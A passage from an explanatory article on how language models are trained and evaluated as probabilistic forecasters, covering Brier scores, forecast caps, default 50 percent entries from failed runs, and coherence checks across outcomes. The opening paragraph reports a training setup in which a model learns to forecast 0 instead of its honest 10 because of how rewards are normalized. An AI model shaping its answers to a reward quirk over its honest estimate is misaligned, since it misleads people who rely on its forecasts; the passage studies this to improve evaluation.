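The honest forecast of 10 earns a better reward on average. After the division, however, training depends only on which forecast did better each time. A forecast of 0 does better nine times out of ten, so the model learns to forecast 0.

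When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, only 7.9 percent of forecasts fell in the two outer tenths of the scale, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched into Chinese. After they added penalties for such output and another 100,000 questions, the share was 13.1 percent. The best version, which averaged seven answers from a model trained with a related method, had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the model before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market's score was still much better, at 0.151.

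How far a forecaster's answers are from 50 percent is therefore easy to change and has little to do with how much the forecaster knows. The same model, trained on the same outcomes, gave extreme or moderate forecasts depending on one step in the calculation. A developer who preferred models with more extreme forecasts would have chosen the version that gave 0.000.

Developers can limit the damage by capping forecasts. Murphy's system never submits a number below 2 or above 98 percent. Under the Brier score, replacing 100 with 98 helps whenever such events happen less than 99 percent of the time, but the gain is small. If they happen 95 percent of the time, the expected score improves from 0.050 to 0.048. A cap matters far more under a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for a 0 percent forecast of something that happens. A cap also keeps extremized forecasts from going too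 far, since the √3 rule turns a 95 percent forecast into one above 99 percent.

### Looking for a heap at exactly 50

Hardly any of this research separates forecasts near 50 from forecasts of exactly 50. Schoenegger and colleagues plotted their forecasts and found a peak close to the middle, but they didn't count the exact 50s. No published study of newer models seems to include a histogram that shows a heap at exactly 50.

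Forecasting records can include 50s that no model gave. Murphy's system records 50 percent when a run fails to submit a forecast. Without the written summary of evidence, Kimi K2.5 submitted a forecast on 6.2 percent of market questions, so nearly all of its recorded answers would have been 50s from the software. Murphy therefore left these results out. Turtel and colleagues gave unreadable answers a Brier score of 0.25, the same score as an answer of 50 percent.

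Defaults like this can also make a combined forecast look too cautious. If four runs give 95 percent and a fifth crashes and is recorded as 50, the average falls to 86. Averaging the log odds instead gives 91. An analyst who didn't know about the crash might well attribute the drop to the model's caution.

Checking whether forecasts for all the possible outcomes of a question add up to 100 percent could help identify uninformative 50s. A model that gives every outcome a 50 percent chance will pass the simplest check, which adds its forecasts for an event and its opposite. It will fail when a question has more than two outcomes, since four rival candidates at 50 percent each add up to 200 percent.

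Yuan and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.1's forecasts for all the possible outcomes of a question added up to 100 percent. The totals typically missed by about 22 points for an event and its opposite, and by about 47 points for sets of three or more outcomes. Averaging ten runs cut the squared error by 76 percent for the pairs but by only 21 percent for the larger sets, so noise explains only part of the error in the larger sets. Multiplying every forecast by the same number below 1 also reduced the error, so the totals were probably too high.

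A pull toward 50 would produce totals above 100, because most outcomes in a long list are unlikely and the pull would raise their forecasts. So GPT-5.1 may still give unlikely outcomes too much probability when it forecasts them one at a time, even though extremizing didn't improve its forecasts on the original questions. Totals would also exceed 100 if the model focused on one candidate and didn't account for how many others there were. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could count the forecasts of exactly 50 in each set and check whether the number fell when the model had more news to read.
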